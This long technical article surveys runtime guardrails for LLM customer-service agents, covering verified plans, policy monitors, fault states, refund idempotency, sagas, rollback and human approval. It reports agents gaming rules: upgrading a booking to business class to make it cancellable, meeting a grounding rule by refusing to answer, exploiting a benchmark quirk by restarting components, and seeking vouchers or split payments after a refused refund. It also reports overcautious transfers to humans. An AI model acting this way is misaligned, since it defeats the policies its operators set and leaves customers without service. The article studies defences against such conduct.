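Dafny, an existing program for proving that software meets its specification, carries out the proofs.

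### A plan that omits the flown-flight check

He and colleagues illustrate the method with a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation. In this simplified example, the only valid reason to cancel is that the customer booked within the last 24 hours.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Read the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate h, the hours since booking | Check rules |
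| Check rules | None | Cancel if h ≤ 24; Not permitted if h > 24 |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |
| Done | None | Accepting state |
| Not permitted | None | Halting state |

The plan looks reasonable, and it has no dead end. At "Check rules", every possible value of h opens exactly one branch. If the model had written the conditions as h < 24 and h > 24, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have matched neither, and the plan would have failed the second check.

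The fault appears in the policy check. For the proof, Soteria keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path, with their order, arguments and results. On the path to "Done", the log contains one cancellation and no check for flown flights. The rule requires an earlier check for every cancellation, so the proof fails. On the path to "Not permitted", the rule holds automatically because the agent cancels nothing.

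Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the model. The model can repair the plan by adding a state that runs the check and continues only if the result is true. A plan that ran the check but ignored the result would also fail, because Dafny could not prove that the result was true on the path to the cancellation.

For longer requests, the model can combine smaller plans that Soteria has already verified. If a customer asks for a cancellation and a refund, the top-level plan calls a cancellation sub-plan and a refund sub-plan as if they were tools. The verifier reads only the sub-plans' contracts. The cancellation contract guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or, if the policy forbids it, unchanged.

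Checking a whole plan also helps with rules that a gate cannot enforce. If the airline requires a refund after every cancellation, Soteria can reject a plan in which some path includes a cancellation but no refund after it. This guarantees that the plan follows the rule, but the agent may still break the rule by departing from the plan or stopping halfway. The proof also assumes that each tool fulfils its contract, an assumption that fails when a payment call times out.

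### From the plan to the run

During the run, a monitor checks each call against the same rules, blocks any call that breaks them, and returns the reason to the agent. It needs no theorem prover because it only searches a finite list of calls. After a tool returns, the monitor tests the tool's postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the run because the proof relied on a contract that turned out to be false.

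The agent also sees the remaining steps of the plan, which Soteria simplifies as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, Soteria removes the branch that leads to the cancellation. After a refusal, the agent can use the remaining steps to find another way to proceed.

In Soteria's normal mode, the plan only guides the agent. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. The agent may make the lookup even if it isn't in the plan, because reading a record breaks no rule. Soteria's strict mode would block the lookup, because it allows only the transitions in the plan. Strict mode suits high-stakes procedures, but it accepts only fully verified plans. If the model runs out of attempts to produce one, normal mode uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor to check whatever was not verified.

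### What the evaluations found

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write and run code, on household robots and on self-driving cars. It stopped more than 90% of the unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in ten categories of household task, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. Each check took milliseconds. None of these tests involved customer service, where most of the airline's rules concern the order of calls.

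*AgentLTL* tested whether models follow a required order of steps, using 12 artificial procedures at five levels of difficulty and 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools had names like "tool_a" and did simple arithmetic, so general knowledge was no help. Each run was scored by the share of constraints it satisfied, weighted by importance. One gate blocked each violating call with a warning but let an identical second attempt through. It raised the scores of five of the seven models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 0.60 to 0.87) and slightly lowered those of the two that had done best without a gate. A stricter gate, which could end a run after three violations of the same constraint, left three models with lower scores than they had with no gate, because the runs it ended could not recover.

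The score also worked as a training signal. After training on 300 short examples, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered 57% of the benchmark's tasks correctly, up from 13%, and its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The gains are large but come from a single small model on artificial tasks.

Kamath and colleagues ran Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench*, three times each. They compared it with AgentSpec, DynaGuard (a model that judges actions against a written policy), and an agent with no guardrail. These are the results for Qwen3-32B. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

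| Guardrail | Retail: policy followed | Retail: completed | Airline: policy followed | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |

The gains were smaller with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 77.4% of tasks without a guardrail and in all of them with Agent-C, while the share of tasks it completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The researchers also wrote 34 tasks in which a customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as cancelling somebody else's order. No agent with Agent-C carried out the harmful sequence, while Claude without a guardrail did so in more than 20% of the retail cases.

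He and colleagues evaluated Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing tasks. They used four models and compared Soteria with three other guardrails and with no guardrail. With Soteria, no run broke a rule. The best result for any alternative was 93% of tasks without a violation. Task success, which again requires both completion and compliance, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the model and the benchmark. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show where the gains came from:

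| Benchmark | No guardrail: completed | No guardrail: completed without a violation | Best alternative: completed without a violation | Soteria: completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Retail | 54% | 47% | 47% | 90% |
| Toolathlon | 30% | 12% | 12% | 19% |

For most rules, the 100% compliance shows little more than that the monitor works, because the monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule and the evaluation counts broken rules using the same list. A few Toolathlon rules are different because they require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. For those rules, the perfect score suggests that the plans helped.

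Task success is a more informative measure, but it combines completing the task with following the rules. GPT-5.4-mini completed 60% of the airline tasks with either AgentSpec or Soteria. Soteria's reported 10-point gain comes entirely from violations in a sixth of the tasks completed with AgentSpec. On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a guardrail (19% against 30%), although it broke a rule in most of the tasks it completed without one. On the retail tasks, the improvement does reflect more work getting done. Without a plan, Opus often gathered everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it had a plan.

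Most of the benefit seems to come from combining plans with the monitor, and little from the proofs alone. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, an unverified plan gave 44% success. Verification raised this to 46%, sub-plans to 50% and the monitor to 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash the figures were, in the same order, 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. He and colleagues did not test unverified plans together with the monitor, so it is unclear how much verification adds when plans and the monitor are combined.

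The main figures come from one attempt per task. When the researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget for repairing plans, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80 using Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail, because Soteria makes a new plan after every message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria was cheaper ($0.43 against $0.97).

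A gate that applies a rule correctly should never let the agent break it, so AgentSpec's score of 79% suggests that its versions of the rules did not cover everything the evaluation counted. Kamath and colleagues attribute the shortfall to AgentSpec's language, which they say cannot express conditions on a tool's state. But AgentSpec conditions can be any function a developer writes, so part of the shortfall may be due to how the competing team translated the rules.

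### From prose policy to formal rules

The obvious way to save work is to have a language model translate the policy. Models usually produce rules with correct syntax, but correct syntax does not guarantee the right meaning. Suppose a model swaps the two calls in the Agent-C version of the flown-flight rule:

```
before(
  check_no_flown(id = r1), True,
  cancel_reservation(id = r2),
  r1 == r2
)
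```

Agent-C would accept this rule, which requires a cancellation before every check. The gate would then let the agent cancel without checking, and would block the agent from checking first, which is the correct order.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language had the right meaning. This language describes the actions available in a planning problem, what each requires and what it changes. Translating one sentence of airline policy is a different task, so the benchmark result does not predict how often a model would get the flown-flight rule wrong. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low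 because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field.

Other results are more optimistic. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate prose into Agent-C rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Wang and colleagues intend a user to review such rules before they take effect, which seems necessary given how many hazards were missed.

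The chance of a mistake grows with the number of rules in a policy, as it does with the number of steps in a task. If a translator has a 95% chance of getting each of Soteria's 24 airline rules right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 24 right is about 29%.

He and colleagues therefore used a model only for the first draft. They inspected every rule, then went through the policy clause by clause to confirm that each enforceable restriction on changes had at least one formula. This took a few hours per benchmark. They still found wrongly encoded and missing rules later, while auditing their results, and corrected them. The policies were short and the people checking them were experts in formal methods, so an airline with a longer policy should expect to find mistakes too.

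In *AgentLTL*, people write the constraints directly in terms of the tools and their arguments, so no translation from prose is needed. This removes one source of error but requires someone who understands both the logic and the airline's business.

### Why following a rule does not show that the rule is right

A proof in Dafny shows that a plan satisfies a formula. The proof doesn't include the prose policy, so it can't show whether the formula matches that policy. Customers complain when a wrong rule is too strict, but when it is too loose, every run passes and the compliance score stays at 100%.

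Soteria's published airline rules seem to contain two examples of this, although the listing abbreviates some conditions and the code may be stricter. *τ²-Bench* allows an insured customer to cancel if the insurance covers the reason. The published formula checks only that the customer has insurance, so it also lets an insured customer cancel after simply changing plans. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formulas check that the flight was cancelled or delayed and that the amount is one of these two, but not that the amount matches the event. An agent could therefore pay a family of four $400 for a delay, twice what the policy allows, without breaking a rule.

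Agent-C's published example has a similar gap. The retail policy permits a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may still catch the error.

A policy written in prose sometimes does not settle what the rule should be. In one run without a guardrail, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, yet the benchmark gave the run full credit. Soteria's monitor would have stopped this run because the agent never checked for flown flights. But if the agent had run that check and looked up the upgraded reservation again, its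 cancellation would have satisfied the published rules. The airline has to decide whether customers may do this and, if not, write a rule about the cabin they originally booked.

An agent can also satisfy a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. One rule in *AgentLTL* requires every name, file path or number in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool's output, so an answer that contains none of these passes automatically. Instructing three models to answer only from what they had looked up raised compliance with this rule, but most of the gain in the two larger models came from refusals to answer. In the tests of artificial procedures, one model had a compliance score of 0.87 but got 43% of the answers right, while another had a score of 0.74 and got 94% right.

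A formula can match its English wording and still do harm in a case nobody considered. One of Soteria's airline rules requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to check whether any of its flights have already been flown before transferring the customer to a human. This usually adds one tool call, but if the checking tool is down, the rule could prevent the agent from transferring the customer to someone who can help.

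## Fault states: what happens after a refusal or a failure

If the tool that checks whether any flights have been flown is down, the gate has to block the cancellation. The customer still needs an answer, so the airline should decide in advance what the agent may do next. Researchers have paid less attention to recovery than to other parts of agent design. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that the field concentrates more on storing and retrieving that information than on making repairs when it turns out to be wrong.

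### What a fault state has to specify

For each kind of fault, the airline has to settle what triggers the fault state, what the agent may still do, what the harness records, who may clear the fault, and where the task resumes. Here is a possible entry for a refund call that gets no reply after the agent has cancelled reservation R:

| Item | Refund outcome unknown |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The refund call for R has gone out, and no definite answer has arrived within 30 seconds |
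| Allowed | Read R; look up the refund; tell the customer that the airline is checking it; transfer the customer to an employee |
| Refused | Everything else, including a second refund, a voucher, and a message that the refund succeeded |
| Recorded | The exact call, the time it went out, the confirmed cancellation, and the result of every lookup |
| Who clears it | The harness, once the payment provider gives a definite answer; otherwise an employee who can read the provider's records |
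| Where the task resumes | At the notify stage if the provider paid; at the refund stage if it definitely did not |

The trigger must be something software can detect, such as a timeout, an error code or a result that violates the tool's contract. The agent is not allowed to clear the fault, because if it wrongly believed the refund had failed, it could issue a second one. The gate used up the refund permission before the call, so if the provider did not pay, whoever clears the fault has to issue a new permission.

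The actions allowed in a fault state must not depend on the part that failed. For example, a transfer that requires a booking lookup won't work while the booking system is down. The harness should also store the fault on disk so that a restart doesn't clear it.

The model may already be writing its next call when the fault begins. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution in TaskVM, a system whose agent operates ordinary applications through their screens. TaskVM divides a task into numbered epochs. When the user pauses the task and changes it, a new epoch begins and TaskVM discards any action the agent proposed in the old one, but this does not reverse an action that has already been sent.

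### Five responses and when each is wrong

The harness can respond to a fault in several ways, and the wrong one can make things worse:

| Response | Suitable for | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and let the agent retry | A call with a mistake the agent can correct, such as a missing lookup | The call may already have taken effect |
| Hold | A question that somebody can answer soon | A deadline will pass, or the facts will change, before the answer comes |
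| Stop | An agent that behaves strangely before it has changed anything | A half-finished task is already harming somebody |
| Restore a snapshot | Errors in the agent's own history or working files | The agent has since caused effects that the snapshot does not cover |
| Compensate | A confirmed effect with a known counterbalancing action | The effect may never have happened |

The last row matters a lot for payments. If a duplicate $300 refund never went out and the airline charges the customer to reverse it, the airline has wrongly taken $300 from the customer.

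A gate can also change an action instead of blocking it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six alternatives to a plain yes or no: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the arguments, defer until a condition holds, and roll back. For example, the gate could defer a refund until the booking system confirms the cancellation. Tallam's design also fails closed, meaning an action goes ahead only if every component that enforces the decision confirms it. This is a good default for an action that has not started, but it does not help a customer whose task is already half done.

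### A refund that may or may not have gone through

When the $300 refund call times out after the cancellation, the payment provider may have paid the refund, rejected the request, or never received it. It may also still be processing the request. The airline cannot tell from the timeout which of these happened.

Suppose 100 refunds time out this way, and the provider has already paid 60 of them. If the harness retries every refund without checking, the airline pays 60 customers twice and loses $18,000. If the harness never retries, 40 customers don't receive the $12,000 in total that the airline owes them. Neither rule avoids both errors, so the harness has to check whether each refund was paid.

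1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a single-use request identifier and stores it with the reservation number and the amount.
2. The harness sends the identifier with the refund request. No reply arrives, and the fault state begins.
3. The harness asks the provider for the status of that request. If the provider paid, the task moves on to the notice. If the provider rejected the refund, the task returns to the refund stage.
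4. If the provider has no record of the request, the harness waits and asks again, because the request may still be on its way.
5. If there is still no record, the harness sends the same request again with the same identifier. A provider that supports such identifiers pays only if it has not already done so. Otherwise, it returns the earlier result.
6. If the provider supports neither lookups nor identifiers, the airline has to wait for the provider's statement of completed payments and compare it with its own list of attempts. This comparison is called reconciliation, and it can take days.

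The identifier works only if it stays the same through every retry, restart and restored snapshot, so the harness should create it, not the model. A new refund, such as one for a baggage fee, needs a new identifier even if the amount is the same. The airline has to know how long the provider stores identifiers, because a later retry can pay the customer again.

SoundGate's key serves a similar purpose, but on the airline's side of the connection. The gate can use it to refuse a second attempt, but not to find out whether the first one arrived. The provider can find that out by checking the identifier against its own payments. If the airline uses both the key and the identifier, the gate has to treat the resent request as part of the original release, or it will refuse the retry as a duplicate.

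The final e-mail needs less care. If the mail server's reply is lost, the agent can usually send the message again, since a duplicate confirmation does the customer no harm. The right response to an unknown outcome therefore depends on how much harm repeating the action would do.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

During the lookup, the agent does nothing that could move money. This is the right restriction, but the customer still has no seat or confirmed refund. When a task can cause harm if left half done, stopping the agent is not always safe.

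In the airline task, stopping is most harmful between the cancellation and the refund. Stopping after the refund leaves the customer with the money but no confirmation, which is a much smaller problem. The airline can shorten the harmful period by testing the customer's payment method and the connection to the payment provider before it cancels anything. If the lookup is likely to take days, an employee could pay the customer at once and accept the risk of paying twice.

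EU law already uses the idea of a safe state. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow human overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define that state, so the provider has to work out what it means for a particular system. For a refund agent, a button that only ended the program would stop the agent without necessarily reaching a safe state. (Such an agent probably falls outside the Act's high-risk categories anyway.)

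The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone these duties, The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

Before the airline can choose a response, it has to know which effects it can take back. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

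- Idempotent actions, as they use the term, change nothing outside the agent. Reading a reservation is one.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken e-mail, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or none at a reasonable cost. Deleting the only copy of a record is an example.

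Whether an action is reversible can depend on its circumstances. An airline can reverse a cancellation while the seat is unsold and the old fare is still available, but an hour later it may only be able to offer another flight.

Zhai and colleagues point out that improving the model cannot remove these limits, because even a better planner cannot unsend an e-mail. The airline has to change the tools or the order of the steps, for example by delaying irreversible actions until everything else has succeeded.

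The classes also help when a customer changes a request partway through. Zhai and colleagues propose returning to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. This removes the conflict without redoing earlier work that still fits. If the customer decides after the refund that they would rather have travel credit, the agent keeps the cancellation and starts again from the refund. If the customer wants the seat back, the agent has to undo the cancellation too.

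They tested the rule in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. The results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those produced by starting over, and the agent threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps. However, the published algorithm undoes everything after the chosen point, including actions that still fit the new request. If the agent had arranged a wheelchair for another trip just after the refund, the algorithm would cancel the wheelchair too.

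A gate could also use reversibility to decide whether to allow a call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed call. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and refuses the call if the score is below 0.8. On *τ²-Bench*, the gate raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but the strongest model's fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

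These scores measure completed tasks, so the gate may have prevented harm that the benchmark did not count. Still, whether an action can be reversed is a poor guide to whether it is permitted. The airline wants the agent to send confirmation e-mails, which are irreversible, and an unauthorised seat change may be reversible. Reversibility is more useful for deciding how much evidence the gate should require.

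### Sagas and the order of compensation

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987 for long database transactions. A saga is a sequence of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ. Each takes effect by itself and has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ to C₁, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

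In the airline task, T₁ is the cancellation, T₂ the refund and T₃ the notice. If the provider rejects the refund, the saga runs C₁ to reinstate the reservation. But other people can see a saga's intermediate results, so another customer may already have bought the seat, in which case C₁ also fails. It may be better to go forward and refund the original customer by another method.

A timeout causes a worse problem. The saga rule compensates for the steps before Tⱼ but not for Tⱼ itself, on the assumption that a failed transaction had no effect. If the refund went through and only the reply was lost, reinstating the reservation gives the customer both the seat and the money. The harness has to find out whether the timed-out step took effect before it starts any compensation.

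*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of agents. Its main example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the train booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight. It stores the inputs and result of each booking, the action that would reverse it, and the dependencies between bookings, so the agents can replan only the affected part of the trip. The traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees.

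Chang and Geng keep these records outside the model because models lose track of constraints. In one of their tests, Claude 3.7 had to replan a family dinner after a flight delay. Its new plan left the oven unattended, although the task required someone to stay at home while the food was cooking. The tests, from March 2025, are planning problems of this kind, so they provide little evidence of how well the compensations would work on real bookings.

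Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations. It raised the scores of four of six models on airline tasks but only one of six on retail tasks. Because they adapted the idea to their own setup and did not reproduce the full system, this is weak evidence against SagaLLM itself.

### Undo and retry

Compensation works much better when the agent controls the whole system it is repairing. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, the networks of programs behind large websites. The agents may take only actions they can undo. If an agent tries to delete a file, for example, its tool moves the file to a backup instead.

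Each repair attempt is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. STRATUS saves the current state and calculates its severity, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
2. The agent carries out its repair.
3. STRATUS calculates the severity again. If it is no higher than before and the system has not crashed, the repair stays.
4. Otherwise, STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order, and the agent tries a different repair.

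Suppose the severity starts at 15. A software upgrade that raises it to 22 and then lowers it to 11 stays in place. A faulty upgrade that ends at 30 is undone, which returns the severity to 15. Because every attempt ends at or below the severity it started from, no series of attempts can leave the system worse off. Chen and colleagues prove this assuming that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing is exact. The guarantee covers only the state after each attempt, so customers may well notice a problem while the severity is at 22.

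On 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine, and the best competing agent solved six. Chen and colleagues then tested STRATUS with parts removed. Limited to a single attempt, it solved two problems. With retries but no undo, it solved three, probably because each failed repair left more damage for the next attempt to deal with. The sample is small, but the gap between three and nine is large.

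On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight problems, it exploited a quirk of the test by restarting the failing component, which removed the fault. A real misconfiguration would usually survive a restart. Evidence from live services is limited for a different reason, because every report comes from the operator that built the ag
ents, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field.

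STRATUS depends on being able to restore the recorded configuration of a cloud service, but the airline can't restore a customer's bank account or inbox that way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that effects on outside systems may need compensation that a simple undo doesn't provide.

TaskVM works with applications that it does not control, so it shows the user which steps it can reverse, which it can only compensate for, and which are irreversible. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it fully completed 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two agents without these features, but it took more than twice as long. It restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it, while the other agents, which had no restore command, did so in none.

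Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise replayed tasks with TaskVM and with an ordinary chat interface. They rated their control over recovery at 5.6 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.6 with the chat, and 11 of them used rollback with TaskVM, compared with 2 with the chat. But when the researchers first scored the corrections, the same number had succeeded with each interface, 12 of 35.

### Restoring or forking a run

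A harness can return a run to an earlier point by restoring a snapshot, or fork it by starting a second run from the same snapshot. After either, the run's state may contradict something the agent has already done. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a snapshot, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. Then it restores the snapshot to compare a second supplier. The restored history contains neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier too.

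To prevent this, the harness needs a record that the agent cannot change and that restoring a snapshot does not reset. The record has to link each call to the particular action it stands for, because a list of past calls may not show whether a new call repeats an old one. Suppose an airline customer is owed two baggage refunds of $50 each, and the agent proposes a $50 refund after a restoration. The agent could be repeating the first refund or attempting the second for the first time, and the text of the call may be identical either way. If the call repeats an earlier action, the harness reuses the old authorisation and its result.

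The record also has to include what the task still requires. If the airline owes both refunds, a restored plan with only one breaks no payment rule, but the customer loses $50. Zheng and colleagues let a change drop a required result only if the agent has already achieved it or whoever required it has agreed.

The checker lists every way the changed task could finish without breaking the policy. It then removes those that could leave a required result unreachable. If none remain, the harness refuses the change.

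Sometimes two plans are safe separately but not together. A company might normally require approval before it releases new software, but in an emergency allow a release first and a report afterwards. If a forked task has to keep both options open, the checker rejects the fork because the agent has no safe first step. Whether the agent releases the software or waits for approval, it rules out one of the two procedures.

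Zheng and colleagues verified the checker's logic in Lean and tested it on tasks with up to 128 possible results. The guarantee assumes that every tool call passes through the harness. It also covers only what the harness has authorised, which may differ from what has happened. If the refund was in a fault state when somebody restored the snapshot, its outcome is still unknown, so the fault state has to continue.

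An airline could skip building the checker and follow a simpler rule, restoring the agent's history but never the permissions, the payment record or the list of open faults. The harness would then add all later effects to the restored history, so that the model's input includes them before it proposes anything.

### Retries and other routes after a refusal

The right number of retries depends on what each attempt can do. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes another system for repairing online services, in which a planning agent can propose a repair up to three times. After each rejection, the agent is told which constraint it broke. Rejected repairs never run, so a retry adds little besides delay. STRATUS allows nine retries of repairs that did run, which is reasonable only because it can undo them. For the airline, resending a refund with its original identifier is harmless, but each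 new identifier creates another chance to pay twice. When a fallible model judges the calls, each reworded request is also another chance for a bad refund to be approved.

After a refusal, an agent may also look for another route to the same goal. The airline often wants this, as when a customer's card has expired and the agent should look for another valid payment method. But if the customer is not entitled to a refund, the agent should not offer a voucher of the same value, split the amount into smaller payments, or ask another agent to pay. A model can try such workarounds without bad intentions, because after the refusal it still has its goal and the rest of its tools.

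The gate can handle this by grouping actions according to their effect. A single limit on the money and credit the airline gives out for reservation R would cover refunds, vouchers and compensation, whichever tool or agent issues them. The harness can also count refusals for each purpose. After three refused attempts to give money for R, it could enter a fault state in which the agent may only explain the decision or transfer the customer.

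The wording of the refusal should depend on the rule. When the agent has skipped a required check, the gate should name the check so that the agent can run it. Soteria also shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan. When the policy forbids the refund, detailed feedback is more likely to help the agent find a gap in the rules, so it seems better to tell the agent that the decision is final and what it may still do for the customer.

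### Approvals that nobody answers

A held action needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who use the company's agent software, gives an example with expense claims. The software waits up to seven days for an answer, sending a reminder after four hours and alerting a manager after 24 hours. If nobody answers in that time, the developer can escalate again or reject the claim automatically.

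These times would not work for a cancellation that depends on the 24-hour limit. If the agent requests approval 23 hours after the booking, the reminder comes three hours too late. The harness should calculate the deadline from the facts behind the request and alert a second person while there is still time. It should also record when the customer asked, so that an employee can honour a timely request even if the airline answered late.

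How the harness should treat an unanswered approval request depends on the stage. Before the cancellation, it can treat silence as a rejection, because the customer still has the seat. After the cancellation, rejecting the refund by default would leave the customer with neither the seat nor the money, so the harness should pass the request to someone else until somebody decides. In either case, the harness has to close the old request when it expires. Otherwise, a supervisor who opens it a week later could approve a refund that a colleague has already paid.

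## Where to place human approval and how well it works

A supervisor who answers approval requests promptly can still let a mistake through, because the request may come after the money has gone or the supervisor may approve it without reading it. The airline therefore has to decide when in the task to ask for approval and what to show the supervisor.

### What a reviewer can still prevent

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that involves the user at several points. The agent first writes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent acts. During the run, the agent asks for approval of high-stakes actions, and the user can interrupt it at any time. At the end, the user can check the result against the agent's actions. An airline could also have its agent ask for approval between stages, for example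 when the agent has finished its lookups and is about to cancel.

| Approval of | What the reviewer can still prevent | What the reviewer can miss or no longer stop |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | Every effect | Facts the agent has yet to look up, and later departures from the plan |
| Each action | The proposed action | Effects of earlier steps |
| A stage boundary | Everything in the later stages | Effects within the stage that has just ended |
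| The finished result | Only effects that the software has held back | Every effect that has committed |

Plan approval can clear up misunderstandings quickly. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can correct the plan in a few seconds. But in the airline task, the agent has not yet read the fare when it writes the plan. It can only write "refund the fare", so a supervisor who approves the plan agrees to a refund of unknown size.

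For this task, the best single place to ask for approval seems to be the boundary before the cancellation, when the agent has looked up the fare and whether the customer has flown but has not changed anything. One approval can cover both cancelling reservation R and refunding $300, provided the gate then restricts the agent to those values. Approving each action separately would add a second request before the refund, when the customer has already lost the seat and refusing is much less useful.

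Reviewing the finished result usually comes too late to prevent harm, but software can hold back some effects until a person has reviewed them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes. The agent works as if it had changed the files, but the originals stay the same until the user reviews and commits the changes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. Staging file changes cannot hold back actions outside the file system, such as a refund. It also does not help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

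### A model for spacing the checks

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, these users typically went back to the beginning, searched step by step for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model looks for the schedule that takes up the least of the user's time. It uses these quantities:

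- p_i is the probability that the agent gets step i right, if everything before it was right.
- c is the time the user needs to confirm that the task is on track.
- d is the time needed to inspect one step when searching for an error.
- f is the time needed to tell the agent how to fix it.
- r is the time the agent needs to redo one step.

The times can differ from step to step, but keeping them constant makes the formula shorter. The model is based on the assumptions that an error spoils all later steps until somebody corrects it, and that a user who checks can tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

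Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let V(i) be the expected time still needed from step i under the best schedule. Then the expected time is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ_m P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)],

where m runs from i + 1 to j. If there is no error, the user confirms and the task continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects every step from i + 1 to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The calculation then continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible j. A program finds it by working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check.

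Zhou and colleagues give an example of a five-step task whose steps have success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Let c, d and r each be one minute. The correction time f can be left out because every error needs a correction no matter where the checks are placed.

1. With only step 5 to go, V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives 1.53 minutes.
2. With steps 4 and 5 to go, a check after step 4 leads to an expected 3.06 minutes, while waiting until step 5 leads to 2.39. The user should wait.
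3. The same comparison for the earlier steps puts the first check after step 2 and the next after step 5.

| Schedule | Expected time for checks and repairs |
|---|---|
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 minutes |
| After every step | 9.0 minutes |
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 minutes |

The first two steps often go wrong, so they are worth checking before the agent builds on them. The last three are reliable enough to run together.

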